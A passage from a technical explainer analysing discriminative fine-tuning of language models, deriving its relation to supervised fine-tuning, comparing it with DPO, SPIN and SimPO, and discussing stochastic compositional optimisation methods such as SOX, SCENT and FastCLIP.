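$$s_\theta(y,x)=\log P_\theta(y\mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_\theta(y,x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log P_\theta(y\mid x),$$

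where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The main method, DFT, uses the plain log-probability. A cheaper variant, DFT2, uses the length-normalised one. The two scores lead to very different objectives.

### Does supervised fine-tuning ignore wrong answers?

SFT trains only on correct answers, but its loss still penalises any probability the model gives to wrong tokens. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) presents the loss as a comparison between the model's distribution and a target that gives the observed token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only when every other token has zero probability. Each gradient step lowers a wrong token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) also notes.

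A language model's log-probabilities for whole answers already include a normalising denominator. The probabilities of all texts sum to one, so raising the probability of a good answer lowers the total probability of the other texts. An image classifier's raw scores can all rise together, so it needs a denominator to make the correct class's score rise relative to the others.

The consequence for DFT is a short derivation from its formula, though not a result that Guo and colleagues report. With the plain log-probability as the score, $\exp(s_\theta/\tau)$ equals $P_\theta^{1/\tau}$, and the log-sum-exp term for one prompt becomes

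$$\tau\log\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}P_\theta(y'\mid x)^{1/\tau}.$$

At $\tau=1$ the sum is the total probability of all texts, which is 1 for any parameters, provided the model always ends its answers eventually. The logarithm term and its gradient are therefore both 0, and only the SFT loss remains.

At $\tau=1$, the log-sum-exp term does not distinguish DFT from SFT, although Guo and colleagues describe it as the part that penalises bad outputs and separates the two methods. Their example about 9.11 and 9.9 describes a real weakness of SFT, but the exact DFT objective at $\tau=1$ has the same weakness.

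### What other temperatures do

For temperatures other than 1, the extra term measures how widely the model spreads its probability over answers. The standard quantity is the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha(P)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_y P(y)^\alpha.$$

If $k$ answers are equally likely, it equals $\log k$ whatever the order. Higher orders give more influence to the likeliest answers, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the formula becomes the ordinary (Shannon) entropy. Substituting $\alpha=1/\tau$ turns the DFT loss on one example into

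$$-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;(1-\tau)\,H_{1/\tau}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

DFT is therefore SFT with an extra term that rewards spreading probability across answers when $\tau<1$ and penalises it when $\tau>1$. At $\tau=0.5$, the order is 2, and the extra term is half the logarithm of the probability that two independent samples from the model are the same answer.

Suppose a prompt has one right answer and two wrong ones. Two models both give the right answer a probability of 0.5, but one gives the wrong answers 0.4 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.25 each. Both models rank the right answer first.

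| Temperature | Loss with (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | Loss with (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau=0.5$ | 0.259 | 0.203 |
| $\tau=1$ (same as SFT) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| $\tau=2$ | 1.702 | 1.763 |

SFT cannot tell these models apart. DFT at $\tau=0.5$ prefers the model without a dominant wrong answer, and at $\tau=2$ it prefers the other. (The losses in different rows are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

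The gradients show how the preference arises. If each answer has its own adjustable logit, SFT pushes down the logits of the first model's two wrong answers with gradients of size 0.40 and 0.10. With the discriminative objective at $\tau=0.5$, the sizes are 0.38 and 0.02. The gradient on the more probable wrong answer is now 16 times as large as the gradient on the other, instead of 4 times. One would expect this concentration on hard negatives from a KL adversary at a low temperature.

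How much this helps depends on how people sample from the model. If they draw answers in proportion to its probabilities, both models are right half the time. But developers often sample at a lower temperature, which sharpens the distribution. Sampling whole answers at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. The right answer then comes up 60% of the time from the first model and 67% from the second, and these percentages are exactly the discriminative likelihoods at $\tau=0.5$. We can therefore think of DFT as maximum-likelihood training for a model whose users will sample whole answers at temperature $\tau$. Ordinary software applies the temperature one token at a time, which is equivalent for one-token answers but only roughly so for longer ones.

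This reading also shows what DFT does when a prompt has several valid answers. Let $p^*(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of answers in the data. The expected loss is lowest when the discriminative likelihood matches $p^*$, so the best model satisfies

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{p^*(y\mid x)^\tau}{\sum_{y'}p^*(y'\mid x)^\tau}.$$

SFT reproduces the proportions in the data, while DFT below $\tau=1$ flattens them. If 80% of the answers take one form and 20% another, the optimum at $\tau=0.5$ is 67% and 33%. Texts that never occur in the data still get zero probability, but errors that do occur become more common. A mistake that makes up 1% of the answers to a prompt rises to about 9% at $\tau=0.5$, or to 1.6% at $\tau=0.9$. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ would bring it back to 1%, but sampling at the usual temperature of 1 keeps the inflated rate.

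Most fine-tuning datasets have one answer per prompt. A model that could fit each prompt separately would put all its probability on that answer at any temperature. The flattening still matters because networks learn from many similar prompts together, and the answers to those prompts differ.

### From all answers to a few samples

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so Guo and colleagues estimate the sum from samples. For any distribution $P_i$ that can produce every text,

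$$\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}\exp\Big(\frac{s_\theta(y',x_i)}{\tau}\Big)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim P_i}\left[\frac{\exp(s_\theta(y',x_i)/\tau)}{P_i(y')}\right].$$

Dividing by $P_i(y')$ corrects for some texts being sampled more often than others. $P_i$ is the base model before fine-tuning, usually prompted with an instruction that encourages bad answers. The samples don't depend on the current state of training, so a developer can generate them all beforehand.

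Guo and colleagues mainly trained Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, on two datasets. MetaMathQA contains 395,000 mathematical questions with worked answers. UltraFeedback contains about 61,000 preference pairs on general topics, from which they kept only the preferred answers. They produced the UltraFeedback negatives by telling the base model that it was an unhelpful assistant, then sampling up to 320 tokens at a temperature of 0.7, choosing each token from the 50 most likely. They used four negatives per UltraFeedback prompt, two in each of two passes through the data, and twelve per mathematical question, four in each of three passes.

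The appendix to the paper lists the temperatures that they tried and chose for the losses:

| Training data | DFT: tried | DFT: chosen | DFT2: tried | DFT2: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 |

The temperature chosen for DFT, $\tau=1$, was the highest tested, so the experiments leave open whether a higher value would have done better. At $\tau=1$ the exact DFT objective equals that of SFT, so calculating the log-sum-exp term exactly would have had no effect on training. Yet DFT trained on UltraFeedback averaged 62.84 on seven benchmarks, against 61.79 for SFT. If that difference is real and comes from the loss, the cause must be how the samples approximate the sum.

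Guo and colleagues' training curves show that the sampled DFT loss has an effect that the exact loss does not. The log-probability of the right answers followed roughly the same course under DFT as under SFT, but the log-probability of the sampled negatives fell under DFT. Two runs with the same objective and data should not differ in this way.

The number of negatives explains much of it. With $m$ negatives and $\tau=1$, a straightforward estimate of the loss is

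$$-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)+\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{P_\theta(y'_j\mid x)}{P_0(y'_j\mid\bar x)}\right),$$

where $P_0$ is the base model and $\bar x$ is the prompt with the bad instruction. As $m$ grows, the average tends to 1 and the loss tends to that of SFT. With $m=1$, the logarithm and the average no longer interact, and the loss becomes $\log P_\theta(y'\mid x)-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$ plus a constant. Averaged over the possible negatives, this is the SFT loss minus the KL divergence of the badly prompted base model from the model in training. It rewards the model for getting away from that base model, with no limit on the distance.

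Using four negatives is much closer to using one than to using infinitely many. Guo and colleagues smooth the estimate with a moving average over visits to the same prompt, but each prompt appears only two or three times during training.

The example about 9.11 and 9.9 shows how a sampled negative changes the update. In the difference of the two answers' log-probabilities, the tokens they share cancel:

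$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x)-\log P_\theta(y'\mid x)=\log p(\text{"9"})-\log p(\text{"11"}).$$

Gradient descent on the single-negative loss lowers the logit of "11" and raises the logit of "9", each with a gradient of magnitude 1, and leaves all other logits at that position alone. Under SFT, the gradient on the logit of "11" has a magnitude equal to the token's probability, so it is 0.40 when the probability is 0.40 and shrinks as the probability falls. The sampled loss does what Guo and colleagues wanted from DFT, as long as the wrong answer is among the samples. However, the cancelled tokens no longer train the model to phrase its answer, as they do under SFT.

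The source of the negatives should not matter either if the estimate is accurate, because changing $P_i$ would then affect only how noisy the estimate is, not the objective. In the UltraFeedback experiments, the average was 62.84 with an instruction to be unhelpful and 62.35 with an instruction to be truthful. The difference is small, but it fits the view that the model learns something from the kind of negatives it is given. The sampling settings could also contribute, because sampling at temperature 0.7 from 50 tokens draws from a sharper distribution than the base model's own. Dividing by the base model's ordinary probabilities would therefore not fully correct for how the negatives were sampled.

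### Why DFT2 depends on its negatives

DFT has to keep the base model's probabilities available during training in order to weight the samples. DFT2 drops the weights and so avoids this cost, which in one comparison on four GPUs reduced training time from 9.2 hours to 7.3. It uses the length-normalised score and replaces the sum over all texts with an average over the set $S_i$ of $m$ sampled negatives:

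$$F_2(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tau\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{y'\in S_i}\exp\Big(\frac{s_\theta(y',x_i)-s_\theta(y_i,x_i)}{\tau}\Big)\right).$$

This is the log-sum-exp loss on score gaps, in which an adversary reweights the sampled answers, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from equal weights. DFT2 is therefore a robust objective in the strict sense, though the adversary can reweight only four or twelve sampled answers, which don't include the right answer.

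Guo and colleagues present DFT2 as an approximation to the objective over all texts. With the length-normalised score, however, that objective is infinite. At every position, at least one of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary has a probability of $1/K$ or more. Choosing such a token each time produces a text of any desired length whose average log-probability is at least $-\log K$. Each of these texts contributes at least $K^{-1/\tau}$ to the sum, and since there is no longest text, the contributions add up to infinity. (Requiring each text to finish with an end marker changes one token, whose effect on the average normally disappears as the text gets longer.)

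A length limit makes the sum finite but not useful. Suppose a model always gives two next tokens probability 1/2 each. It can generate about a million texts of 20 tokens and a trillion of 40, all with the same length-normalised score. The longest permitted texts would dominate the sum, so the objective would mostly concern texts near an arbitrary length limit. The plain log-probability avoids this problem at $\tau\le1$ because longer texts share a fixed amount of probability.

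Guo and colleagues offer two justifications for the approximation. The first is that texts sampled from the base model score far higher than random ones, which they confirm with a histogram. That is true of individual texts, but there are vastly more random ones. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $e^{1037}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. Even if a typical one has an average log-probability of −10 and contributes only about $e^{-33}$ at $\tau=0.3$, their total contribution far exceeds that of any sampled set.

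Their other justification is that sampled texts have roughly equal length-normalised scores, which would make the missing weights unimportant. Whether the scores are close enough depends on the temperature. At $\tau=0.1$, a difference of 0.2 per token changes an answer's weight by a factor of 7.4. If the scores were so close that the weights made no difference, the log-sum-exp would behave like an ordinary average instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring rival answer.

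DFT2 is better understood as an objective in its own right, defined by its set of negatives. Changing the instruction, sampling temperature or length limit used to generate the negatives changes the objective, even if the prompts, answers and formula stay the same.

The temperatures of DFT and DFT2 are on different scales. For 200-token answers, a difference of 0.1 in the length-normalised score equals a difference of 20 in total log-probability. DFT2 at $\tau=0.1$ is therefore about as sensitive to differences between such answers as a loss on total log-probabilities would be at $\tau=20$.

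### Comparison with DPO, SPIN and SimPO

Preference methods also raise one answer relative to another, and two of them are especially close to DFT. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPIN, which also generates negatives from the model itself. SPIN starts from a model that has already had SFT. In each round, the current model answers the training prompts, and the next model is trained to distinguish those answers from the ones in the dataset. That next model then generates the negatives for the following round. The loss is the DPO loss, with the previous round's model as the reference.

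One of their examples shows that a "negative" answer may not be worse than the preferred one. The question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer is by bus, and training treats the model's answer, that 55% use cars, as the rejected one. Driving is the usual way to commute in most English cities, so the rejected answer may well be nearer the truth, even if the model invented the figure.

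SPIN and SFT have the same ideal solution. Chen and colleagues note that the SFT loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the data, and they prove that SPIN's training reaches its global optimum only at that same point. There the generated answers are indistinguishable from the real ones, so contrasting them provides no further training signal. Chen and colleagues turned to SPIN because further SFT on the same data had stopped helping. DFT, by contrast, never refreshes its negatives, so its loss can keep pushing the model away from the base model's answers even when the model is already very unlikely to produce them.

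Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, take judged preference pairs and remove the reference model. Their loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win. The score is the same length-normalised log-probability as in DFT2, multiplied by $\beta$.

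Meng and colleagues give two reasons for this score. First, DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, so training can lower the loss on a pair without making the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. If the reference log-probabilities are −120 for the preferred answer and −100 for the rejected one, moving them to −115 and −105 lowers the loss, although the rejected answer is still far more probable. They found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Second, a total log-probability tends to fall with each extra token, so training has to inflate the probability of long texts for a long preferred answer to score above a shorter rejected one. When they removed the length normalisation, the model wrote longer and worse answers.

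DFT uses total log-probabilities but largely avoids this bias, because it divides each negative's probability by the base model's. A long answer has a low probability under both models, so most of the effect of length cancels. The base model effectively serves as a reference model. At $\tau=1$, the logarithm of this ratio is DPO's reward with $\beta=1$, except that the base model is given an instruction to answer badly.

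| Method | Score of an answer | Treatment of negatives | Usual source of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta$ × log-probability ratio to a reference | Logistic loss on each pair | Judged pairs |
| SPIN | As in DPO | As in DPO | The previous round's model |
| SimPO | $\beta$ × average log-probability | Logistic loss on each pair, with a margin | Judged pairs |
| DFT | Log-probability | Log-sum-exp over all texts, estimated from weighted samples | The base model |
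| DFT2 | Average log-probability | Log-sum-exp over the sampled set | The base model |

When a prompt has several negatives, the pairwise methods extend naturally to an average of one loss per negative. With the logistic loss, this average gives more weight to higher-scoring negatives, but each negative's weight depends only on its own gap. Guo and colleagues argue that such an average, unlike the log-sum-exp loss, does not give more weight to higher-scoring negatives, which would be true if the pairwise loss were linear. The difference between the average and the log-sum-exp loss is clearest in the earlier example of three negatives at gaps of 2, 0 and −2, first with those gaps and then after training has lowered each by 6. The temperature and $\beta$ are both 1.

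| Gaps | Loss | Share of the push on each negative | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −2 | Log-sum-exp | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 1 |
| 2, 0, −2 | Average logistic | 58.7%, 33.3%, 7.9% | 0.50 |
| −4, −6, −8 | Log-sum-exp | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 1 |
| −4, −6, −8 | Average logistic | 86.5%, 11.9%, 1.6% | 0.007 |

Early in training, the log-sum-exp loss concentrates more on the hardest negative than the logistic loss does. Once the model ranks all three correctly, the two losses divide their gradients among the negatives in almost the same proportions, but the logistic loss's gradient has nearly vanished while the log-sum-exp loss's is as large as before. I think this difference in size matters more for stability.

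With a single negative, the first difference disappears and only the lack of easing remains. The logarithm undoes the exponential, the temperature cancels, and the DFT2 loss on the example becomes

$$\tau\log\exp\Big(\frac{s_\theta(y',x)-s_\theta(y,x)}{\tau}\Big)=s_\theta(y',x)-s_\theta(y,x).$$

A model can reduce this difference without limit by making the negative less likely. Chen and colleagues considered such a linear loss for SPIN but chose the logistic loss instead, because continued training on the linear loss would drive the negative's score to minus infinity. Adding more negatives does not solve this problem for DFT2. Its loss always lies between the largest gap and that gap minus $\tau\log m$, a range of only 0.42 for four negatives at $\tau=0.3$, so lowering all the negatives together still reduces the loss without limit. In practice, the short training run limits this effect,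 as does the moving average, which starts at 1 and weakens the push when the negatives' terms are much smaller than 1.

Putting the right answer back among the items would provide a brake in the objective itself. With one negative and a sum instead of an average, the loss would be

$$\tau\log\left(1+\exp\Big(\frac{s_\theta(y',x)-s_\theta(y,x)}{\tau}\Big)\right),$$

which is $\tau$ times the SimPO loss with $\beta=1/\tau$ and no margin. Meng and colleagues recommend values of $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5, equivalent to temperatures of 0.4 to 0.5. The methods look less alike in their original notation than they are. What separates DFT2 from SimPO is that it uses several unjudged negatives, omits the margin and leaves the right answer out of the denominator.

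### Other methods called DFT

The abbreviation "DFT" also refers to an unrelated change to SFT, usually called dynamic fine-tuning. SourcePulse's *DFT by yongliang-wu*, a summary of the method's code repository, describes a one-line modification that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model assigns to that token. A token with probability 0.1 then contributes a loss of 0.23 instead of 2.3, while the loss for a token with probability 0.9 hardly changes. The method uses no negatives, and it reduces the weight of low-probability tokens, whereas a robust loss over tokens would emphasise them.

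The two are easy to confuse because researchers test them on the same data. For example, *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) compares a "DFT" with several other SFT variants on UltraFeedback, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Since the comparison is with other SFT variants, this DFT is probably the token-rescaling method, in which case its results are not evidence about the discriminative likelihood.

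## Why are special algorithms needed to optimise these losses?

Developers train on small random samples because, for an ordinary average loss, a sample's gradient is right on average, so the errors at individual steps largely cancel over thousands of steps. A log-sum-exp loss takes the logarithm of an average, which makes a small sample's gradient wrong on average, and more steps don't remove the error. The next-token loss avoids this problem because the model computes every logit at each position anyway, but discriminative fine-tuning (DFT) averages over whole texts, and there are too many to compute them all.

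### The bias of a small sample

Suppose a prompt has two equally common rival answers, whose terms $\exp(\ell/\tau)$ are 1 and 9. Their average $g$ is 5, and $\log 5 = 1.61$. A training step that samples one rival computes either $\log 1 = 0$ or $\log 9 = 2.20$, which average only 1.10.

The gradient estimate is biased too. The gradient of $\log g$ is $\nabla g / g$, and a sample gives an unbiased estimate of $\nabla g$ but not of $1/g$. The true value of $1/g$ is 0.20, but single draws give 1 or 0.11, which average 0.56. In practice, the same sample usually supplies the estimates of both $\nabla g$ and $g$. With one draw, the rival's term then cancels, and the rival gets a weight of 1 whatever its score. The KL adversary would put 90% of its weight on the harder rival, but single draws split the weight equally, which removes the adversary's effect.

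| Rivals sampled per step | Mean of the log | Mean of $1/g$ | Average weight on the harder rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.38 | 70% |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.26 | 83% |
| 8 | 1.56 | 0.22 | 88% |
| All | 1.61 | 0.20 | 90% |

Eight samples are nearly enough here only because the terms differ by just a factor of nine. Guo and colleagues chose a temperature of $\tau = 0.1$ for DFT2 on mathematics. At that temperature, if the average log-probabilities of two answers differ by 0.5, their terms differ by a factor of 148.

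### One stored average per prompt

Wang and Yang (2022), in *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization*, study objectives of the form

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i\big(g_i(\theta)\big),$$

where each $g_i$ is an expectation that belongs to training example $i$. In DFT, $f_i$ is $\tau$ times the logarithm and $g_i$ is the sum over all texts for prompt $i$, written as an expectation over sampled answers.

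Their algorithm, SOX, stores a running estimate $u_i$ of every $g_i$. When example $i$ comes up in a batch, the algorithm computes a fresh estimate $\hat g_i$ from a few samples and mixes it in:

$$u_i \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,u_i + \gamma\,\hat g_i.$$

The other stored values do not change. For a logarithm, the gradient estimate is then $\nabla \hat g_i / u_i$, so the denominator uses samples from many visits, not just the current one. SOX uses the value of $u_i$ from before the update, which keeps the denominator independent of the current sample and helps the proof. It also averages the gradients over successive steps.

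For non-convex problems, which include neural networks, the main theorem is that SOX reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most $\epsilon$ in on the order of $n/(B_1B_2\epsilon^4)$ steps, where $B_1$ is the number of examples per step and $B_2$ is the number of inner samples for each example. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes 16 times as many steps. Plain mini-batch training needs about $1/\epsilon^4$ steps, without the factor $n$, but the number of inner samples per example must grow as $1/\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is around a hundred, while SOX can work with one or two.

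The theorem assumes that $f_i$ and $g_i$ are smooth with bounded slopes, and that samples of $g_i$ and its gradient have bounded variance. A logarithm gets arbitrarily steep near zero, so $g_i$ has to stay away from zero.

This guarantee is a reason to think the design is sound, but it is of little use for predicting how a typical fine-tuning run will go. One pass through the data takes $n/B_1$ steps, so the bound amounts to about $1/(B_2\epsilon^4)$ passes. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two inner samples, that is 5,000 passes, ignoring constants, whereas Guo and colleagues made two or three.

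Later work improves the theory by rewriting the logarithm as a minimum:

$$\log g = \min_{\nu}\big\{g\,e^{-\nu}+\nu-1\big\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is $\log g$. For any fixed $\nu$ the gradient is $e^{-\nu}\nabla g$, which a sample estimates without bias, so the remaining difficulty is keeping $\nu$ close to $\log g$. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization*, show that the older methods do this in different ways. Plain mini-batch training sets $\nu$ from the current samples alone, and SOX's moving average corresponds to one choice of step size. Their algorithm, SCENT, corrects $\nu$ with a step that adapts to its current value. For convex problems it needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss, against $1/\epsilon^3$ in Wang and Yang's general convex result. This guarantee does not cover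 language models, whose training problems are not convex. Wei, Zhou and colleagues also criticise earlier analyses for treating the exponential's slope as an ordinary constant when it can be exponentially large.

Bounded variance is another doubtful assumption for DFT. *LongTails* (2026) gives a convergence guarantee for Adam, a standard training algorithm, under noise so heavy-tailed that its variance may be infinite. Tyurin, Pham and colleagues used AI agents to find this and other new optimisation bounds, with every proof checked in the proof language Lean. But the guarantee does not address the bias that the logarithm creates.

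### The DFT algorithm, step by step

Guo and colleagues adapt the stored averages to language models as follows:

1. Before training, the base model generates the whole pool of negatives, about 244,000 answers for UltraFeedback and 4.7 million for MetaMathQA.
2. Each training step draws 128 prompts with their right answers. It also takes $B$ unused answers from each prompt's pool, two for UltraFeedback and four for mathematics.
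3. The model in training and the base model each compute the probability of every sampled answer $y'$. Their ratio gives the importance weight $w = P_\theta(y'\mid x)^{1/\tau}/P_0(y'\mid\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the prompt with the instruction to answer badly.
4. The stored value $u_i$, which starts at 1, moves towards the average weight of the $B$ answers at rate $\gamma$.
5. The gradient raises the log-probability of the right answer with a coefficient of 1 and lowers that of each sampled answer with a coefficient of $w/(Bu_i)$.
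6. AdamW, a variant of Adam, turns the gradient into a change in the parameters.

Suppose the first visit to a prompt yields two negatives with weights of 0.2 and 0.02, and $\gamma = 0.85$. The average weight is 0.11, so $u_i$ becomes $0.15 \times 1 + 0.85 \times 0.11 = 0.24$. The coefficients are then 0.41 and 0.04. The push on the negative that the model still finds fairly likely is ten times as strong as the push on the other, and the two together are less than half as strong as the pull on the right answer.

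Computers can't store the probabilities themselves. A 320-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.4 has a total probability of about $10^{-127}$, and the smallest number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$. Guo and colleagues therefore store $\log u_i$. With $a = \log(1-\gamma) + \log u_i$ and $b = \log\gamma + \log(\text{average weight})$, the update is

$$\log u_i \leftarrow \max(a,b) + \log\big(1+e^{-|a-b|}\big).$$

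The exponent is never positive, so nothing overflows.

The stored values take almost no memory, one number per prompt. The base model takes far more, because Guo and colleagues' implementation keeps it in memory throughout training. A 7-billion-parameter model occupies about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and it also has to process every negative. Most of this memory use and computation looks avoidable to me. The pool and the base model never change, so a developer could compute each answer's base probability once, when generating the answer, and store it.

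DFT2 avoids this overhead by replacing the importance weight with $\exp(s_\theta(y',x)/\tau)$, where $s_\theta$ is the length-normalised score. The other steps are the same. DFT2 still takes more compute than SFT, since with $B = 2$ the model processes three answers per prompt instead of one. Preference training has a similar overhead.

DFT2 also needs stored averages less than DFT does, because its objective covers only the sampled pool, which has four answers per UltraFeedback prompt. A developer could process all four at every visit and compute the logarithm exactly, but this would double the computation on negatives.

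### What does the moving average contribute?

Guo and colleagues trained DFT on UltraFeedback with five values of $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, the algorithm ignores the stored value and uses only the two current negatives. They averaged the results over seven benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check).

| $\gamma$ | Average | GSM8K | IFEval |
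|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 62.82 | 48.22 | 52.50 |
| 0.85 | 62.84 | 48.22 | 51.20 |
| 0.90 | 62.69 | 47.84 | 50.46 |
| 0.95 | 62.52 | 46.47 | 51.94 |
| 1.00 | 52.45 | 22.14 | 19.96 |

Performance barely changes up to 0.95, then drops sharply to more than nine points below SFT. Guo and colleagues conclude that the moving average is critical for an accurate gradient.

I find that explanation unconvincing. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the new estimate gets 95% of the weight, so the stored value can't be much more accurate than at $\gamma = 1$. Also, these runs used $\tau = 1$, where the exact value of $g_i$ is 1. The most accurate stored value would therefore be the starting value, never updated, and training with it on properly weighted samples would amount to SFT plus noise.

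A better explanation is that the starting value of $u_i$ weakens the push on a prompt's negatives as they become unlikely. The total push is the negatives' average weight divided by $u_i$. On the first visit with $\gamma = 0.85$, the push is 1 when the average weight is 1, 0.43 when the weight is 0.1, and 0.06 when it is 0.01. At $\gamma = 1$, the average weight cancels, so the push is always 1, however unlikely the negatives are. Even $\gamma = 0.95$ keeps some of the weakening, with a push of 0.17 at a weight of 0.01.

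The benchmark scores are consistent with this explanation. At $\gamma = 1$, scores on GSM8K and IFEval, which require the model to write its answers, fall by more than half, while scores on the five multiple-choice tests fall by about one to seven points. Continually lowering the probability of ordinary text would plausibly damage writing first. Training at $\gamma = 1$ with a small constant added to the denominator could test the explanation, because the constant would again limit how far training lowers these probabilities, without using the memory.

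### Few visits and long answers

A moving average needs repeated visits to each prompt, and fine-tuning provides very few. With 128 prompts per step, a pass through UltraFeedback takes about 480 steps and a pass through MetaMathQA about 3,100. By the time a prompt is seen again, its stored value comes from a model hundreds or thousands of updates old.

The starting value can matter even more than the staleness. Take DFT2 on mathematics, with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, and suppose the negatives have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token throughout. Their terms are then $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, far below the starting value of 1. The total push on the negatives is 12% of its full strength at the first visit, 73% at the second and 98% at the third and last. The first pass is therefore mostly length-normalised SFT, and the contrast comes in later. This schedule may be useful, but it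 results from an arbitrary starting value.

DFT has a separate problem because its importance weights multiply over tokens. Suppose the current model gives a sampled answer 0.01 less log-probability per token than the badly prompted base model did. Over 320 tokens, the typical weight is $e^{-3.2}$, or 0.04, although the average over all possible samples is 1. Rare samples with very large weights raise the average to 1, and a pool of four will seldom contain one. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed, the mean square of the weights is about 600, and it would take around 600 samples per prompt to reduce the standard error of the average to the size of the average itself.

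In SCENT's analysis, this ratio of the mean square to the squared mean also determines how hard the problem is. More storage would help only slowly, since two visits with two negatives each give four samples. DFT2's different objective nearly removes this source of variance. At $\tau = 0.3$, a difference of 0.01 per token changes a term by only 3%, whatever the answer's length.

### Evidence from image-caption training

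The stored averages have been tested for longer in CLIP training, where the negatives for an image are the captions of other images. *FastCLIP* (Wei, Ye and colleagues, 2024) stores two values for each image-caption pair, one for the image and one for the caption. On 315 million pairs, with batches of 5,120 and about 42 passes through the data, it reached 64.49% on ImageNet, compared with 62.90% for OpenCLIP, an open implementation that uses only the current batch. The methods also differ in how they set the temperature, so the stored averages may not account for the whole gain.

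Ignoring the stored values does far less harm in OpenCLIP than in DFT, where it lowered performance by ten points, because OpenCLIP's denominator includes the matching caption, which keeps the loss from falling without limit.

FastCLIP also improves the choice of $\gamma$. In theory $\gamma$ should be near 0, but earlier work used values near 1. Wei and colleagues start at 1, when the model is changing quickly and old estimates are of little use, and lower $\gamma$ over the course of training. Compared with a constant $\gamma$, this raised the average score on 38 tasks by 0.6 to 2.1 points across three variants and two datasets. The best final value was 0.2, whereas the best constant was 0.6 or 0.8. A schedule like this can have little effect when each prompt appears only twice.

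Wei, Lin and Yang (2025), in *NeuCLIP*, point out that the error of the stored averages grows with the ratio of dataset size to batch size. Their results on the same 38 tasks allow a rough check, with the number of passes worked out from the training budgets:

| Training pairs | Passes | OpenCLIP | FastCLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 37 | 21.84 | 24.74 | 2.90 |
| 9.2 million | 33 | 27.91 | 31.50 | 3.59 |
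| 13.7 million | 23 | 37.78 | 38.45 | 0.67 |
| 192 million | 7 | 54.58 | 54.72 | 0.14 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 56.25 | 56.68 | 0.43 |

The gain is large only for the two smallest datasets, which also had the most passes. The number of passes may not be the cause, because data quality, batch size and model also vary between the rows. However, the bottom row is the closest to fine-tuning, and its gain is small. NeuCLIP replaces the stored values with a small network that predicts each normaliser from the current embeddings, so a pair's estimate can be updated before the pair is sampled again. NeuCLIP scored 57.34 on the billion pairs.

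### Larger batches and weights within a batch

The direct way to reduce the bias is to use larger batches. OpenCLIP's developers have trained with batches of 84,000 or more on 1,024 GPUs. With a batch size of 33,792 and 400 million pairs, they reached 67.00% on ImageNet, higher than FastCLIP's result on less data.

Adding negatives takes more computation for language models than for CLIP. In CLIP, every caption in the batch serves as a negative for every other image, so a batch of 5,120 supplies 5,119 negatives per image with little extra computation. DFT's negatives are answers to a particular prompt, so adding prompts to the batch doesn't give any prompt more negatives, and each extra negative requires running the whole model on another answer. More negatives also didn't reliably improve DFT's results. Guo and colleagues' DFT average was 62.33 with one negative per step, 62.84 with two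 and 62.47 with four. They suspect overfitting, though differences this small may be noise.

Robust methods that reweight prompts or preference pairs are easier to optimise, because they need one average over the dataset rather than a separate average for each prompt. The simplest method applies the softmax to the losses in each batch, as the KL version of robust DPO does. This biases the weights towards equality, as in the example with terms of 1 and 9. If 10% of prompts are legal questions, 43% of batches of eight contain none, and no reweighting within those batches can favour legal questions. For convex problems, Wei and colleagues cite an analysis in which the batch size must grow as $1/\epsilon$ for the loss to come within $\epsilon$ of its minimum.

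A stored average is more attractive here than in DFT because there is only one number to store. Every step updates it, so it never gets as stale as a value that is updated only when a particular prompt is sampled again. It also lets a batch of hard examples count for more than a batch of easy ones, whereas weights computed within a batch always sum to one. However, the size of the updates then varies from batch to batch, and a few mislabelled pairs with very high losses can produce a very large step.

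## How well does discriminative fine-tuning perform against supervised and preference training?

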